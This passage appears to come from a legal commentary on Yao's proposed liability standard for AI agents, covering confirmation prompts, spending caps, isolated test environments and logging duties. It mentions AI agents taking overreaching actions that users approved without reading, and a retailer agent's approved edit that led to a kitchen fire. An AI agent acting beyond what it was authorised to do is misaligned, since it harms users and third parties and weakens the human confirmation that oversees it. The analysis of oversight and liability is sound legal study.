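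Asking users to confirm only a few serious actions should help, but they may still answer carelessly. In Yan's experiment, people approved nearly half of the overreaching actions even when they saw only flagged ones. Yao also accepts other controls, such as spending caps and isolated test environments. These could prevent some harm even if the user clicked without reading, so a court would be wrong to treat confirmation as the essential safeguard.

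He considers it an advantage that judges could check for these safeguards without understanding machine learning. A judge can see whether an agent asks before spending money or keeps a log. But this also makes the standard easy to satisfy on paper. The retailer's agent already asks for confirmation, and its developer could call the one-line summary a description of the planned action. A court would have to examine whether the summary gave the clerk enough information to refuse.

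Yao deals more carefully with users who turn prompts off. A user's knowing choice of an autonomous mode, after a clear and specific warning, could reduce the developer's share of the blame, but it would not excuse every harmful action the agent then took. Claude Code's developer, for example, made automatic review the default. A programmer who never opened the settings did not make an informed choice to give up manual approval, so under Yao's approach the developer should find it harder to shift responsibility to her.

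The requirement to keep logs may be the easiest part to adopt. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep records it controlled. According to A&O Shearman, the UK taskforce thinks English judges can already do something similar when a defendant's missing records make it harder to prove what caused the harm. If the retailer had deleted the record of what its clerk saw before approving the edit, a judge could give the man whose kitchen burned the benefit of the doubt.
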